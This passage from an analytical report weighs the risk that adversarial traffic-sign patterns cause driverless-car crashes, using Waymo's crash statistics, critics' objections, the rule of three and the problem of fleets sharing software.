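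The share of such cars on the road is unknown because the researchers did not identify the vulnerable car. Their paper lists 2023 US sales for 13 leading brands with sign recognition. The five brands that might have made the car each had between 3.4% and 17.7% of those sales. The middle value for $f$, 10%, is about halfway between those two figures. The low value of 1% applies if the smallest of the five brands made the car and the attacker picks at random from the six designs, two of which work. The high value is 50% because one of the two cars that recognised stop signs was vulnerable.

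All three values are uncertain, because cars of the same brand can differ and untested brands could be more or less vulnerable. The test recorded only dashboard displays, so it provides no evidence about $w$.

### The crash record of driverless cars

Driverless cars have no driver to lower $u$, and no published test measures how well their remaining safeguards work against a hidden sign. Their crash record includes errors from every cause, so it can at least provide an upper bound on the harm attacks have done so far.

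Waymo reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. They were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. For crashes with a serious injury or a death, the rates were 0.01 and 0.21. The company's figures imply that its cars had about three of these more serious crashes and that human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance.

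Waymo employees and partners wrote many of the published comparisons. A 2024 paper by Kusano and colleagues covered 7.1 million miles, and a later one by the same group, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), covered 56.7 million. The insurer Swiss Re and Waymo carried out a third study, which counted liability claims instead of police reports. It found large reductions in claims, even compared with cars that have modern driver assistance, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026).

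The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body, made its own comparison of Waymo and human drivers from federal crash reports. It first removed duplicates and incidents too minor for an ordinary driver to report, which left 64 driverless Waymo crashes in about 50 million miles, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers.

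| Comparison | Driverless miles | All crashes or claims counted | Injuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kusano and colleagues, 2024 | 7.1 million | 55% fewer police-reported crashes | 80% fewer injury crashes |
| Swiss Re and Waymo | 25.3 million | 88% fewer property-damage claims | 92% fewer injury claims |
| IIHS | About 50 million | 68% fewer police-reportable crashes | 81% fewer injury crashes |
| Waymo | 271.3 million | 82% fewer crashes with an airbag deployment | 82% fewer injury crashes |

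IIHS and Waymo closely agree on injury crashes, which is good evidence that the reduction is real. The size of the overall reduction is less certain because IIHS had to judge which crashes a person would have reported. Its results also varied by city, with 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco, and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. If the researchers had counted 50% more crashes for Waymo, the overall reduction would still have been about 53%.

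These estimates cover only Waymo, the only company that publishes its driverless mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types across all operators, which doesn't require mileage. This comparison can show whether junction crashes make up an unusual share of the total, but not how often any company's cars crash.

Crash type matters because a missed stop sign would mostly cause crashes at junctions. Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, where human drivers would have had 404. It also had seven with pedestrians and nine with cyclists. If attackers had secretly caused all 31, the rate would be about 11 per 100 million miles. The true rate is probably zero or close to it, but this upper limit holds even if every attack went unrecognised.

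### What critics dispute

*We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, January 2026) collected objections from several researchers. Henry Liu of the University of Michigan said that Waymo had driven mostly on city streets with limits of 35 mph or less, so comparing it with ordinary human driving was unfair. But Waymo leaves freeways out of its benchmark and weights it towards the areas where its cars drive most. This answers much of Liu's objection, but it also means the results do not extend to faster roads.

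Phil Koopman, an emeritus engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, pointed out that Waymo's cars drive about half their California miles without passengers, so fewer people are on board to be hurt. This would lower injury rates even if the cars drove no better. But it can't explain the similar fall in airbag deployments, because airbags fire whether or not anyone is in the car.

Koopman's objection about software is harder to answer. Companies keep updating it, and he suggested that they "reset the odometer" after a major update. Waymo replies that splitting the data into short periods would leave too few crashes to analyse. Both points are fair, so the crash record is an average over past versions of the software. Missy Cummings, now at George Mason University, adds that it reflects an unknown amount of help from remote staff.

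The sharpest disagreement is about deaths. By January 2026, Waymo cars had been involved in two fatal crashes in about 127 million miles. Matthew Raifman of the University of California, Berkeley, divided the crashes by the miles and got a higher death rate than for American drivers. Two crashes are too few to support that conclusion, because the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 5.7 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. The comparison also counts a crash against Waymo even when other vehicles are involved, whereas the national rate divides deaths by the miles driven by all vehicles.

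The two crashes are weak evidence about Waymo's driving. In the first, a Tesla going 98 mph hit a line of cars at a red light, and one of those cars then bumped an empty Waymo. *Are Waymos Really More Dangerous?* (Miller, 2026) notes that this one crash made up a third of the statistical case in a report claiming that Waymos are more dangerous than New York's professional ride-hail drivers. In the second, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo, fell, and was hit by another car, according to the Tucson news article *Data*.

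The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* disagrees with Zipper, citing a serious-injury rate about a tenth that of human drivers. It quotes a supporter of this view who agreed that analysis by outsiders would be more credible, and the IIHS study has since provided some. The evidence now clearly favours Waymo on serious injuries, but Waymo says it has not driven enough miles to draw a conclusion about deaths.

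### The rule of three

A simple rule gives the most that a clean record can prove. Suppose an event happens at a constant rate of $r$ per mile, and each mile is independent of the others. The chance of no events in $N$ miles is $e^{-rN}$, where $e$ is now the mathematical constant 2.718. The highest rate compatible with a clean record at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

$$e^{-rN} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad r = \frac{\ln 20}{N} \approx \frac{3}{N}.$$

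If a fleet drives 100 million miles without a death, the upper bound on its death rate is 3 per 100 million miles. NHTSA estimates the rate for all US driving at 1.02 in the first half of 2026 (Fox 32 Chicago, *Illinois traffic deaths drop 20% in first half of 2026*, 2026) and 1.10 in all of 2025 (NHTSA, *Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025*). The National Safety Council's estimate for the first half of 2026 is 1.12 (NSC, *Traffic Fatalities Down Slightly in First Half of 2026*). By any of these figures, a fleet with no deaths over 100 million miles could still be more than twice as deadly as human drivers. At the 1.02 rate, a fleet exactly as deadly as human drivers would have no deaths over that distance about 36% of the time.

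A fleet would need to drive about 294 million miles without a death to bring the bound down to 1.02. CleanTechnica's *Why autonomous vehicles need billions of miles* (2025) makes the same point about rare events, and Koopman estimates that Waymo will need about 2 billion miles for a clear comparison of deaths.

The rule is even less reassuring for attacks. No confirmed attack has caused a Waymo crash in 271.3 million miles, so the upper bound is about 1.1 such crashes per 100 million miles. If investigators would recognise only one attack in ten, the bound rises to about 11. The middle estimate in the worked example, which was for a different kind of car, was 0.0076 per 100 million miles. Confirming a rate that low would take about 40 billion miles without such a crash, or about 200 years at Waymo's pace of about 100 million miles in the first half of 2026.

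### Attackers adapt, and fleets share software

The rule of three also assumes that the future resembles the past, but attackers adapt. They can keep whichever design works and share it. The absence of attacks so far may mean only that few people have had a reason to try. A working pattern also becomes more useful to an attacker as more cars run the same software.

Shared software makes the cars' failures correlated. Imagine two fleets of 4,000 cars, where each fleet averages one crash every 100 days. In Fleet A, the cars fail independently. In Fleet B, cars crash only when a shared weakness is triggered, which happens on one day in 10,000, and 100 cars crash that day.

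| Over ten years | Fleet A | Fleet B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected crashes | 36.5 | 36.5 |
| Chance of no crashes at all | Practically zero | 69% |
| Chance of a day with three or more crashes | 0.06% | 31% |
| Chance of a day with 100 crashes | Practically zero | 31% |

Fleet B would probably have a perfect record for a decade. Its miles are not independent evidence, because all 4,000 cars are exposed to the same weakness at once. The rule of three should therefore be applied to days rather than miles, and ten years without a shared failure would still be consistent with a rate as high as one about every 1,200 days.

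Driverless fleets have already had failures that affected many cars, though no attacker caused them. When a power cut knocked out San Francisco's traffic lights on 20 December 2025, many Waymo cars stopped and blocked major junctions. In May 2026, Waymo stopped using freeways in Phoenix and other cities because of how its cars handled construction sites. The second case also shows an advantage of central control, since the company could withdraw every car from the dangerous roads at once.

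A physical attack is unlikely to produce Fleet B's worst day. A sticker affects only the cars that pass it, and after one or two crashes the police would close the junction and the operator would send its cars elsewhere. To cause a hundred crashes in a day, an attacker would have to alter many signs at busy places before anyone noticed the first. Small clusters of crashes seem more likely, particularly among privately owned cars, because no dispatcher can divert them.

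A pattern that fools one make of car usually fails on others, which limits the damage further. On a street with mixed traffic, one pattern would probably affect only a small share of the cars. This protects a city much less if one company runs nearly all of its driverless taxis.

Software updates help too, but the first one may not be enough, as with Waymo's school-bus fault. An update may also fail to remove a weakness, since the dirty-road patches often worked on more than one version of openpilot's lane model. But an attacker gets no warning when an update breaks a pattern, so a long campaign is harder to plan.

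### Severity and likelihood

Researchers who stress severity mostly focus on what happens once an attack is in place. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claims that its altered signs consistently fooled a commercial system in real driving conditions, which would mean a high $f$ for that system. Wang and colleagues found a much lower $f$ across several cars but still treat the attacks as a serious hazard. They chose a 25 mph sign partly because such limits are common near schools, where a child may be crossing. Sato and colleagues' argument that the dirty-road patch is dangerous depends on a high $u$.

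Those who stress that a crash is unlikely dispute different terms. Gilmer and colleagues argue that someone who wants a crash can simply knock down the sign. This concerns $e$, because few people would then bother with an adversarial pattern. The 2023 simulations lowered the estimate of $w$ for the older stop-sign attacks. Tesla has replied to nearly every demonstration that the driver must stay attentive, which amounts to claiming that $u$ is low. Tesla's claim has the weakest support, since drivers have often failed to step in during both tests and real crashes. The argument about $e$ is the strongest because it fits the lack of confirmed attacks, but it is also the one that a single determined group could overturn.

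The two camps can agree on every number and still disagree about priorities. The formula counts all crashes equally, but someone worried about severity may care more about a rare day with many crashes than about the same number spread over years. Koopman expects the public to judge robotaxis incident by incident, whatever the net statistics show. For example, in October 2023, a car operated by the driverless-car company Cruise dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet after another driver had knocked her into its path. California regulators concluded that Cruise had been less than truthful about what happened, and General Motors closed the company in December 2024.
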